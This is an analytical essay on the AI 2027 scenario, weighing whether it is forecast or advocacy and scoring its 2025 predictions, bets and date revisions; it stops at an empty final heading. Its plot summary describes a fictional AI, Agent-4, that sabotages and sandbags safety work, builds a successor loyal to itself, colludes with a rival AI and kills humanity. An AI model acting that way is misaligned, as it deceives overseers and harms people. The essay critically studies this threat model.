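# AI 2027: Forecast or Advocacy?

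## What AI 2027 says and what its authors say it is for

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superhuman artificial intelligence. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it as a website on 3 April 2025, together with five research supplements on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. In the ending its authors found most plausible, nearly everyone is dead by 2030. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

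The authors call AI 2027 a forecast and deny that it recommends anything. Critics have called it fear-mongering, hype that helps AI companies, or policy advocacy presented as prediction.

### The story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its American competitors trail it by three to nine months. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional and stands in for firms such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba.

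OpenBrain plans to build AIs that are good at AI research and then use each one to build the next. An AI that writes code and runs experiments helps the company find better training methods sooner, and those methods produce a more capable AI, which speeds up the search again. AI 2027 expresses this speed-up as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier excludes the other source of progress, buying more computing power.

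| System | When | What it can do | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Codes well under supervision, fails at long tasks | 1.5 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Nearly matches top experts at building and running experiments | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Does the best human coder's work, faster and more cheaply | 4, rising to 10 by June |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Does AI research better than any human | About 50 |
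| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Far exceeds the best human researchers | No figure |

In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but its research speeds up only 50-fold because the copies have to share a limited stock of chips for experiments. By December the company has superintelligence, which *AI 2027* defines as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, lasts nine months. The authors chose 2027 as the single most likely year, although their median estimates were later, and they add that that year's events could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster.

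The United States and China are in an AI arms race. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research into one collective under DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The White House retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. In July OpenBrain announces that it has built artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and sells a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public.

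Meanwhile, OpenBrain fails at alignment, the effort to give an AI the goals its makers intend. It trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at hard tasks, and its staff can check honesty only in narrow fields where right answers are easy to verify. Agent-4 ends up pursuing research success and influence, treating the company's rules as an annoyance, and quietly sabotaging the safety work that might expose it. Researchers find a clue to the sabotage when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety tasks, which suggests the model had been doing them badly on purpose. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times* in October 2027. A committee of company executives and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

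The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain, and Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the government, the military and the economy. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that is really a bargain between themselves. In mid-2030 their joint successor releases biological weapons in major cities.

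*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) summarizes the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain finds that Agent-4 is misaligned, shuts it down, and builds a safer system in time. Humans keep control, but only a small group of them holds it. Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, describe this group as an oversight committee of chief executives and officials, including the president. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, an AI 2027 author, used the word "technofeudalism" for this sort of outcome.

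### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project. He worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a shorter story of the same kind, and the group cites its successes as a track record. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, the American research institute. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, handled computing power and security. Thomas Larsen, another main author, founded the Center for AI Policy, which AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes as "an AI safety advocacy organization". He was therefore a professional advocate in a neighbouring cause before he took up forecasting. This is relevant background, but it proves little about AI 2027 itself.

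Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the first version dates from early 2024, more than a year before publication, and that he wrote most of it. The group wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. The authors say they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending". They finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

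This order of work matters to the dispute because someone writing propaganda would normally choose the ending first and reason backwards to it, and the authors say they did the reverse. But this is their own account, and writing forwards guards only against an ending chosen in advance, not against expectations that shape every step. Kokotajlo told a *New York Times* columnist in 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, a figure the columnist repeats in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of his piece on AI 2027. An author with that view who repeatedly asks "what happens next?" will probably reach a bad outcome even without choosing it in advance.

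According to the foreword of AI 2027, about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people informed the scenario. (AI Futures Project gives different numbers elsewhere, citing "more than a dozen" exercises in one place, over 30 in another, and hundreds of reviewers.) In each exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the development of AGI. Past players include AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few with a world war. Every game begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when a superhuman coder has already been built and China already has its weights. The exercises could therefore shape the second half of the story, about governments and rivals, but they could not test whether such a coder would exist by then. The group says it starts there because this is the last moment in the scenario "that feels anywhere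 close to a robust prediction".

The list of reviewers includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who publicly recommended the scenario, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI methods. Everyone on the list read a draft and agreed to be acknowledged, but they do not necessarily accept its claims.

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, joined as a volunteer and rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. The foreword includes the joke that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Alexander spent far less time on the project than the others, but Lifland told Filan that he was "probably a very large contributor to the success".

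The supplements informed the story to different degrees. The group did the computing forecast early and copied its numbers into the narrative, and did much the same for the AIs' goals. It wrote the timelines and takeoff forecasts later. By then, Lifland said, moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the group changed little, and those two supplements mainly explain reasoning it had already used.

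### What the authors say it is for

AI 2027 states in an information box near the top of its website: "AI 2027 is not a recommendation or exhortation. Our goal is predictive accuracy." Both critics and defenders quote this statement. In footnote 4, which is attached to it, Kokotajlo and colleagues observe that people sometimes "mix prediction and recommendation" in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. They write, "We emphatically are not doing this", and hope "that what we depict does not come to pass".

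Where the story splits, *AI 2027* again denies that it is recommending what it describes, this time about the happier branch. It presents the slowdown ending as its authors' guess at how people might most plausibly keep control, not as a roadmap, and says they disagree with many of the choices its characters make. They do think the choice to slow down is better than the choice to race, so the document contains at least one explicit recommendation, though it takes up only a clause. They also promise policy recommendations in later work.

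The printable edition has a different introduction, in which Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they "have no desire to hype AI" and that dismissing talk of superintelligence as mere hype would be a grave mistake.

AI 2027 was not meant only to be accurate, and its authors have said so openly. They hoped to start a broad conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". Alexander wanted the scenario either to make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible" or to get people arguing about specifics. Lifland told Frazier and colleagues that society was paying nowhere near enough attention to the possibility of superhuman AI. He told Filan that stories reach a wide audience and that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. He also said the group wrote two endings partly to learn what success would require, to avoid seeming more certain than it was,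 and to appeal to a wider range of readers.

These aims suggest that they wanted to change minds, but that alone doesn't make them advocates, since forecasters generally want readers to take their forecasts seriously. It is less clear what they wanted readers to do once convinced, and the best evidence is second-hand. Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, criticised the scenario online, and Kokotajlo replied. By her account, he said that policy recommendations would follow, and that they would make more sense to people who already understood where things were heading by default. If her account is correct, the forecast was the first part of a plan that would then turn to persuasion. The group published the second part, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 and labels it a recommendation.

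### The charges, and some definitions

The charge of fear-mongering is that AI 2027 frightens readers and leaves them with nothing to do. In the Reboot podcast episode *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Huang told Jessica that public conversation about AI should be useful, rather than "everyone's panicking and that's kind of it".

The charge of hype is that predictions of imminent superintelligence draw money and belief to the companies building AI. Huang also made a version of this charge, comparing such forecasting to venture capital, where excitement about something attracts the investment that makes it win.

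The charge of advocacy is that the authors are promoting a policy while presenting it as a prediction. Jessica, the podcast's host, came close to making this charge when she said that a forecast changes the events it describes and may, at worst, be "an ideological thing that you're trying to steer people towards". Both women were milder in the conversation than these lines suggest, and Jessica said it had turned out less hostile to AI 2027 than they expected.

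Much of the quarrel comes from using the word "forecast" for several things. A forecast is a statement about what will happen, with a date or a probability, that events can show to be right or wrong. AI 2027 forecast, for example, that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, told in order. It can contain forecasts, but it will also contain details that nobody would bet on. Lifland told Filan that the group tried to write what it thought most likely on the large matters (timing, misalignment, the government's involvement), then filled in particulars it knew to be improbable. He gave the specific goals they chose for the AIs a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Kokotajlo, in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, likewise denied that such a story expresses confidence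 in every event it contains.

A recommendation is a statement of what someone should do. Advocacy is communication meant to move people towards a policy or action, whether or not what it says is true. An accurate forecast can therefore serve as advocacy, and a badly mistaken one can be entirely sincere. Checking whether AI 2027 got its dates right would not settle whether it is advocacy.

### Intention, construction and effect

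Asking whether a document "functions as" forecasting or advocacy raises three separate questions: what its authors intended, how they wrote it, and how it affects readers. The evidence for their intent is what they said, how they drafted the document and what they did afterwards. How they wrote it can be judged from the text, by checking whether it makes claims that could turn out false, whether it gives reasons that support those claims, and whether the prose persuades beyond what the reasons justify. Its effect on readers has to be observed, because it can't be inferred from the authors' sincerity or care.

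AI 2027 could be judged differently by its authors' intent, its form and its effect on readers. Authors who sincerely want accuracy may still choose a form that persuades by suspense. A reader who finishes the race ending may conclude that America should slow down, that it must stay ahead of China at all costs, or that nothing can be done. Huang described a friend in AI safety who found the scenario depressing and discouraging, which is hardly the effect the authors wanted. Footnote 4 is therefore good evidence of the authors' intent but almost no evidence of how the form persuades or how the scenario affects readers.

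Six tests bear on the verdict:

- Can anyone score its claims? A forecast has to be able to fail by a certain date. Jessica suspected that if a predicted event did not happen on time, the authors would reply that the general trend still held.
- Do the authors revise? Forecasters move their numbers when evidence arrives, including when the new number makes a duller headline. Advocates have a reason to leave a useful number alone.
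- Does the reasoning support the story? The supplements ought to lead to the dates and speeds in the narrative without assuming them at the start.
- What does the story form do to judgement? Vivid detail may make a future feel likelier than its own authors believe it to be.
- Whom does it frighten, and whom does it enrich? Both charges concern effects, so they need evidence about readers, investors and companies. A critic's impression of the tone is not enough.
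- What policy does it press? If the plot makes one course of action look like the only sane one, the disclaimers count for less. If readers come away with opposite policies, the charge of advocacy is harder to sustain, or else the advocacy failed.

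## Scoring the dated predictions

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote in *AI 2027* that their concrete predictions "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". Two of them have since graded the 2025 chapters themselves, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they added a note raising the figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

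### What can fail, and when

The early chapters are the easiest to check because they give dated numbers for benchmark scores, company revenue, valuations and computing power, many of which are public. Nobody can yet score the famous later claims of a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence in December 2027. A few minor claims about 2027 will be easy to check when the time comes. For instance, *AI 2027* predicts that by July 2027 AI will make a computer game of 2025 quality in a month, while Taylor G. Lunt predicted the opposite in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* also predicts that 4% of people will name AI when Gallup, the polling company, asks in 2027 for the most important problem.

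Much of the second half of AI 2027 describes what the White House, the Chinese government and the AIs do once AI research has sped up enormously. If no such speed-up comes, those descriptions can't be scored as right or wrong. The team seems to have seen this problem, because when it invited bets, it asked especially for ones that begin "if there's an intelligence explosion in 2027 - 2028".

The AIs' motives are even harder to score. The race ending depends on Agent-4 wanting things its makers did not intend and hiding this from them. A commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that nobody can grade a claim about alignment until something goes seriously wrong, though better methods of inspecting a network's internals might one day provide a measure. Researchers can catch a model lying or sabotaging its work, and each case would support the scenario. But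 good behaviour can't refute it, because a deceptive model that hides well would look the same as an honest one.

Even the central date is hard to score, because the most likely year in a wide spread can have a probability far below half. If 2027 passes without a superhuman coder, that will count against AI 2027, but it won't show that 2027 wasn't the most likely year. For now, any score has to rest mostly on the dated claims about 2025 and 2026.

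### The numbers for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the end of 2025 as their cut-off and scored 15 numerical predictions. The main results were these:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
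| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| Speed-up of AI research | Rising from an early-2025 baseline | At the end of 2025, roughly at the baseline the authors had assumed |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix real problems in open-source software. The best score was 72% when AI 2027 was written. AI 2027 predicted a gain of 13 points within a few months, but the actual gain was 2.5. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also guessed too high, predicting 88% by the end of 2025, when the best model had reached 81%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts, so this is the sort of miss one would expect from a group with short timelines.

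AI 2027 did best on revenue. This result is more impressive because the scenario beat the forecasters in the same survey, who underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

Computing power went mostly as predicted. The possible exception is the largest training run, where *AI 2027* gives Agent-1 about 200 times the computation of GPT-4. Lifland and Kokotajlo guess that by the end of 2025 no company had run anything substantially larger than the training of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They stress how unsure they are, because companies no longer publish these figures, which makes even a precise prediction hard to score.

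The worst result was for the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which drives the plot. The scenario has it reach 1.9 by the end of 2026. The authors now think they overestimated it from the start, because a randomized trial published after AI 2027 found that early-2025 AI tools made open-source developers slower. The trial was run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate for early 2025 and now put the speed-up at the end of that year at about the level they had originally estimated for its beginning.

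They also have little data to measure it with. In a survey AI Futures Project cites, the median estimate from Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding speed. That implies a much smaller effect on research as a whole, which is also limited by the computing power available for experiments. By August 2026, estimates of the speed-up for coding alone ranged from 1.04 times, the low end of a METR study, to 4 times, the average in a newer Anthropic survey. AI Futures Project told readers on its blog that the downward revision "arguably" meant AI 2027 was being graded too harshly here, since AI's contribution had clearly grown during 2025. This is a fair point about the trend but a weaker defence of the forecast, because the scenario needs the speed-up to reach a certain level. In August 2026 AI Futures Project still scored the speed-up as well behind schedule.

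Whether METR's coding time horizon grew faster or slower than predicted depends on which curve counts as the prediction. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory Lifland and Kokotajlo take as central to their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which they had drawn incorrectly. The 0.66 figure is probably the right one for judging the scenario as a public forecast, because readers in April 2025 saw the published curve. The 1.04 figure might be better for judging whether Lifland and Kokotajlo understood the trend.

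### From 65% to a new date

The pace multiplier puts these results on a common scale. It is the speed of real progress divided by the speed AI 2027 predicted, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in two months. OpenAI took six, so the multiplier for this prediction is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. This is rough because whole months are imprecise over such a short period. Counting in days from 3 April gives anything from 0.28 to 0.49, depending on which days in June and October one picks. Lifland has given the group's own figure as 44%, which falls inside that range.

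The same method explains the very low multiplier for research speed-up. After nearly nine months, the authors' estimate of the speed-up was about where the scenario had started. This counted as almost no progress along the scenario's timeline, even though they believed AI had become much more useful.

To get a new date for the takeoff, divide the scenario's waiting time by the multiplier. AI 2027 has the takeoff run through 2027, so it begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At a pace of 0.65:

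- 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, which puts the start in late 2027
- 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, which puts the end in mid-2029

The delay grows from 11 months at the start to 18 at the end. At the later figure of 0.75, the same calculation gives August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, and after adjusting for this with a newer model they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

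The division makes the strong assumption that one multiplier applies throughout the scenario. AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026, but in 2027 AI speeds up AI research, and progress depends on how strong that feedback is. A company could progress a third slower than predicted on the existing trends and then find the feedback much weaker than AI 2027 predicts, or stronger. The 2025 numbers don't rule out either case.

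A subtler problem is that the multiplier treats every shortfall as a delay, so it can't represent an event that never happens. The method does include a step for checking whether reality is "veering off in a different direction entirely", but the forecasters judge that by eye, and their judgement doesn't enter the calculation. Jessica, the podcast host, suspected that the response to a missed prediction would be that the general trend still held. The multiplier is a more disciplined version of that response because it commits the forecasters to a number, which moves the predicted takeoff later, but it can't show that the trend itself is wrong.

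Some lateness was also likely because of how the authors wrote the scenario. Several readers commenting on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check of the early predictions, pointed out that a story in which each step takes its most likely time will usually finish too early. Steps that go well can save only a limited amount of time, while steps that go badly can take years. Since the authors' median dates were later than 2027, a multiplier somewhat below 1 is weak evidence against their wider views, though it is still evidence against the dates they published.

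### Predictions without numbers

Lifland and Kokotajlo also checked the prose of the 2025 chapters and judged most of it on pace. In the scenario, companies in mid-2025 advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, but struggled to get it widely used. The scenario also has coding agents changing the programming profession while the public pays little attention. By September Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $500 million, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. The scenario had people instructing such agents through Slack or Teams, which did not happen much.

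Other correct predictions deserve little credit. AI 2027 explains at length how companies train a model to follow a written specification. The AI Futures Project concedes that this was already true at publication and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one".

The clearest miss was the size of OpenBrain's lead. AI 2027 puts its rivals three to nine months behind, while the authors now estimate that the best American company leads by two months at most. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog disputed even that estimate, because different companies are ahead in different areas and the authors did not name the leader. The miss matters to the plot because both endings depend on whether one company, supervised by one committee, decides to slow down. When several companies are level, a committee at one of them has much less to decide.

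The same commenter noted that the public now gets the best coding models about a month after the companies do. The scenario seemed to imply a much longer period of secret progress. The authors agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it.

A few verdicts look generous. In the scenario, Agent-1 could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons, and the authors called this "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved their models to stricter safety levels. Another reader replied that the companies had taken these steps as precautions. A safety level depends on a company's caution as well as its model's abilities, and Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for its stricter level. There was also much less evidence that a novice could complete the laboratory work.

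AI 2027 predicted no more incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in AI 2027 had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, but Grok's was only partly provoked. The authors left the case open, calling it "a potential counterexample", which seems right.

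AI 2027 has OpenBrain finish training Agent-1 in late 2025. One reader also questioned how the authors could mark most of the claims about Agent-1 as correct, since a graph they had published seemed to give it a time horizon of between a week and a month of work, and no model had come close to that. They appear to have graded the description of Agent-1 rather than the capability behind it. The same description can fit both an AI that writes much of a company's code and a weaker one that helps with it.

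### How far to trust the authors' marks

The authors' most consequential choice in grading their own predictions was how to average the results, and they chose an approach that lowered their score, even though self-marking invites leniency. Grouping the predictions into categories and averaging those gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had gone well for them and which they considered less informative than what AI systems can do. That reason is sound, but the results vary so much between defensible methods that the second digit of "65%" means little.

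In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead scored the predictions again. They estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, up from 65%, with the range depending on the measures and the averaging method. Part of the rise reflects newer data. But they also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions on computing power, which had mostly been accurate. They disclosed this, and there is a case for retiring old questions. Still, the rise does not cleanly measure how much reality had caught up, because the two estimates average different sets of predictions.

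They said their biggest error was in predicting the public salience of AI. One survey measure of it had not moved, but AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before, so they wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. A commenter distrusted that impression because people who work on AI mostly hear from people who care about it. In the discussion, one author suggested that perhaps they should not have tracked salience at all, because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster or slower. He was right about predicting dates, but public opinion has to count when judging AI 2027 as a forecast of the world.

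AI Futures Project found the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", very close to events. It called the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", "more of a miss" because, as far as they knew, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects or made acquiring computing power a priority. The arms race in the second half of the scenario starts with these events, and no multiplier captures their absence as it would a late benchmark.

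A smaller claim shows how much room a grader has. The scenario puts Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's best. One copy of the August post gives the gap on an independent index as about four months, and another copy gives it as seven. Both copies call the prediction "basically right". It may be, but the standard is loose if both figures meet it.

The predictions for the end of 2026 also vary in how easily they can be checked. Anyone will be able to check the group's predictions that a leading company will have $55 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. For time horizons, the group gave two answers. The original model's central trajectory reaches about three working weeks at 80% success, while a trajectory from the newer model, adjusted by hand to keep to AI 2027's schedule, reaches about a year. These differ more than tenfold, and a reader reasonably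 asked which was the prediction. Three weeks is the fairer test because the group published the original model with the scenario.

### What outsiders found

Outsiders have mostly reached similar results, and they disagree more about method than about facts. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written six months after AI 2027 was published, concluded that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September, "late by weeks, not months". The forecast score for OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, was 65%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% at the end of September, and an agent built on GPT-5 reached 70% a few days later.

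In a comment under *Checking in on AI-2027*, Aaron Staley pointed out that the scenario had referred to the original OSWorld, while the scores it was being checked against came from a corrected version. The correction had raised one older model's score from 28% to 36% and lowered another's from 38% to 31%, so it was unclear which way it shifted the comparison.

There was a similar argument over SWE-bench Verified. The check used a score of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came from running the model many times in parallel and having another program choose among the attempts. One commenter doubted that such scores should count. He calculated that even if they did, scores had risen by about two points a month, while AI 2027 had predicted about three. That is about two-thirds of the predicted pace, close to the 65% its authors published four months later.

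*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) covers more predictions, 53 in all. Its author works on AI in Hamburg and has no connection with the AI Futures Project. In April 2026 the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. So 27 of the 53 (51%) were at least on schedule, or 61% of the 44 that were testable. The tracker isn't fully independent, because its author uses the AI Futures Project's own grading as one of the reference points. The author also writes that most of the capability predictions are running behind, yet lists only four predictions as behind. Some of the late ones must therefore be classed as "emerging", a label that can't count against the scenario.

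The tracker claims that the risks have arrived before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that by April 2026 had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws on its own. The tracker matches this to a prediction about Agent-2 dated early 2027, so it counts it as about a year early.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) draws the same parallel. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the timelines supplement and gave the latest dates of anyone involved, so its staff know the project but are not natural supporters of it. They had found the scenario far-fetched, but a year later they saw "an unnerving number of parallels", including the Pentagon contracting directly with leading AI companies and Anthropic keeping Mythos from the public.

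Some of these parallels are looser than others. AI 2027 has officials sidelining individual "AI safety sympathizers" inside OpenBrain in May 2027. In February 2026, the US defence secretary designated the whole of Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused certain terms, and a federal judge blocked the designation. The two events have a similar political logic, but nobody reading the scenario in 2025 would have predicted the second from the first. FutureSearch's forecaster admits that a story's accuracy is hard to evaluate because there is no way to measure how many details were right or how close they came. The same article counts China's near absence from the year's events against the scenario.

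### Why the early hits prove little about 2027

A successful prediction supports a view only to the extent that people with other views expected something else. By this standard, most of the 2025 results are weak evidence in either direction, because AI 2027 was predicting only a few months ahead, mostly from trends that everybody could see. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* doubted that even a hardened sceptic would have been further off. Another commenter, himself a sceptic, said his technical expectations diverge from the scenario only at the start of 2027, when Agent-2 largely automates AI research. He saw that step as a jump and everything before it as common-sense extrapolation.

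Benchmark results also may not distinguish short timelines from long ones. According to Epoch AI's article, a person can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a weaker guide to real-world capability. That person could have made the same predictions for 2025 as Kokotajlo.

Gary Marcus is a useful check because he put his doubts on record within weeks of publication. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, conceded the "stumbling agents" of mid-2025: "We kinda sorta have stumbling agents now". He seriously doubted that AI would be great at helping with AI research by the end of the year. On that he did well. The authors' own grading says that AIs were helping a lot with coding but not as much with the rest of AI research. (They add that they had not predicted help with all of it.)

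His forecast of what would happen instead was less accurate. He thought systems like Agent-1 would probably spend years in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase. Coding agents were unreliable, as he expected, but people still paid for them, and by September Claude Code had half a billion dollars in annualized revenue.

In an earlier list, *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus had also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of the year. The tasks come from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage and are unrelated to the scenario. *2025 in AI predictions*, an independent evaluation, marks him correct. It finds that most of the predictions about 2025 it examined overestimated AI, but notes that people who make bold predictions about the near future tend to be optimists. On the 2025 record, Marcus was more accurate about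 the limits of the technology, and *AI 2027* was more accurate about its commercial growth.

Marcus argued that if good research agents failed to arrive by the end of 2025, everything later in the scenario would have to move back, and the authors did move it back when they divided by 0.65. They disagree about how far. Marcus thought the scenario was early "by years if not decades", whereas the authors' division moved the takeoff by between one and two years. Marcus later said in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027". He may turn out to be right, but this is also a forecast, because he said it before 2027 had started.

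### Two bets

The *AI 2027* team asked sceptics to bet against it and soon confirmed two wagers. In one, Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI will not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with Guillermo Rauch as judge. Lifland recalled in August 2026 that his median for that milestone had been 2030 when *AI 2027* came out, so by his estimate the team was slightly more likely to lose the bet than win it.

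The other bet, with Jan Kulveit, is about the scenario as a whole. Kulveit wins $100 if, as of April 2028, AI 2027 has proved less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's story from 2021. Otherwise, the team wins $800. The judges will come from a list that includes Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, and the three best AIs at the time. The team breaks even if its chance of winning, *p*, satisfies 800*p* = 100(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1/9, or about 11%, so it could accept these terms with very little confidence of winning.

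Kokotajlo's older story, "What 2026 Looks Like", sets a high standard. He told Asterisk that reality had stayed closer to it than even he expected. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) rates 7 of its 9 predictions for 2022 as totally correct, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. It rates one prediction as totally incorrect in each of 2022 and 2023, and five in 2024. If AI 2027 follows the same pattern, its good scores for 2025 will be its best, and its accuracy will decline around the time its most important predictions come due.

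One member of the team publicly disagreed with Kokotajlo about the Kulveit bet, calling the 8:1 odds "criminal" and saying "we're basically giving money away to Jan". If the stakes were as announced, this co-author would have given AI 2027 less than a one-in-nine chance of matching its predecessor. The complaint would make more sense if the announcement had the stakes backwards and the team was risking $800 to win $100, because the team would then need to win eight times out of nine to break even.

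## How the authors have revised their forecasts

The AI Futures Project's revisions to later dates are the most useful for judging whether it is forecasting or campaigning. A campaigner has little reason to postpone a frightening date, because a danger two years away gets more attention than one five years away, and a delay can be expected to bring headlines like Marcus's, that the scenario had "officially been postponed". A campaigner might also move a date earlier, so revisions in that direction have to be judged on the evidence for them.

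Later dates don't prove good faith either, since a shrewd campaigner might give up a year or two to seem reasonable. Revising often doesn't make a forecaster accurate, and someone whose estimate swings with every new result is honest but not very useful.

### The dates and what they refer to

The group has published dates for several milestones, and comparing a date for one with a date for another can make it look as if someone has changed their mind when they haven't. The easiest milestone is the automated coder, reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI 2027's superhuman coder is similar but somewhat stronger. With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The hardest is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top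 human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The table gives each forecaster's median, the date by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of happening. The last row is less precise because in November the authors said only that the event was likely to happen in 2027.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
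| Turn of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The first revision came while the group was still writing *AI 2027*, when Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress expected once AI improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander disclosed this in Astral Codex Ten on launch day, explaining that they had kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had roughly a four in five chance of going more slowly. The more dramatic year stayed in the title, however, and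 the note about medians near the top of the website dates only from November 2025.

Six months after publication, FutureSearch (2025) recalled that it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the group's own forecasters predicted.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

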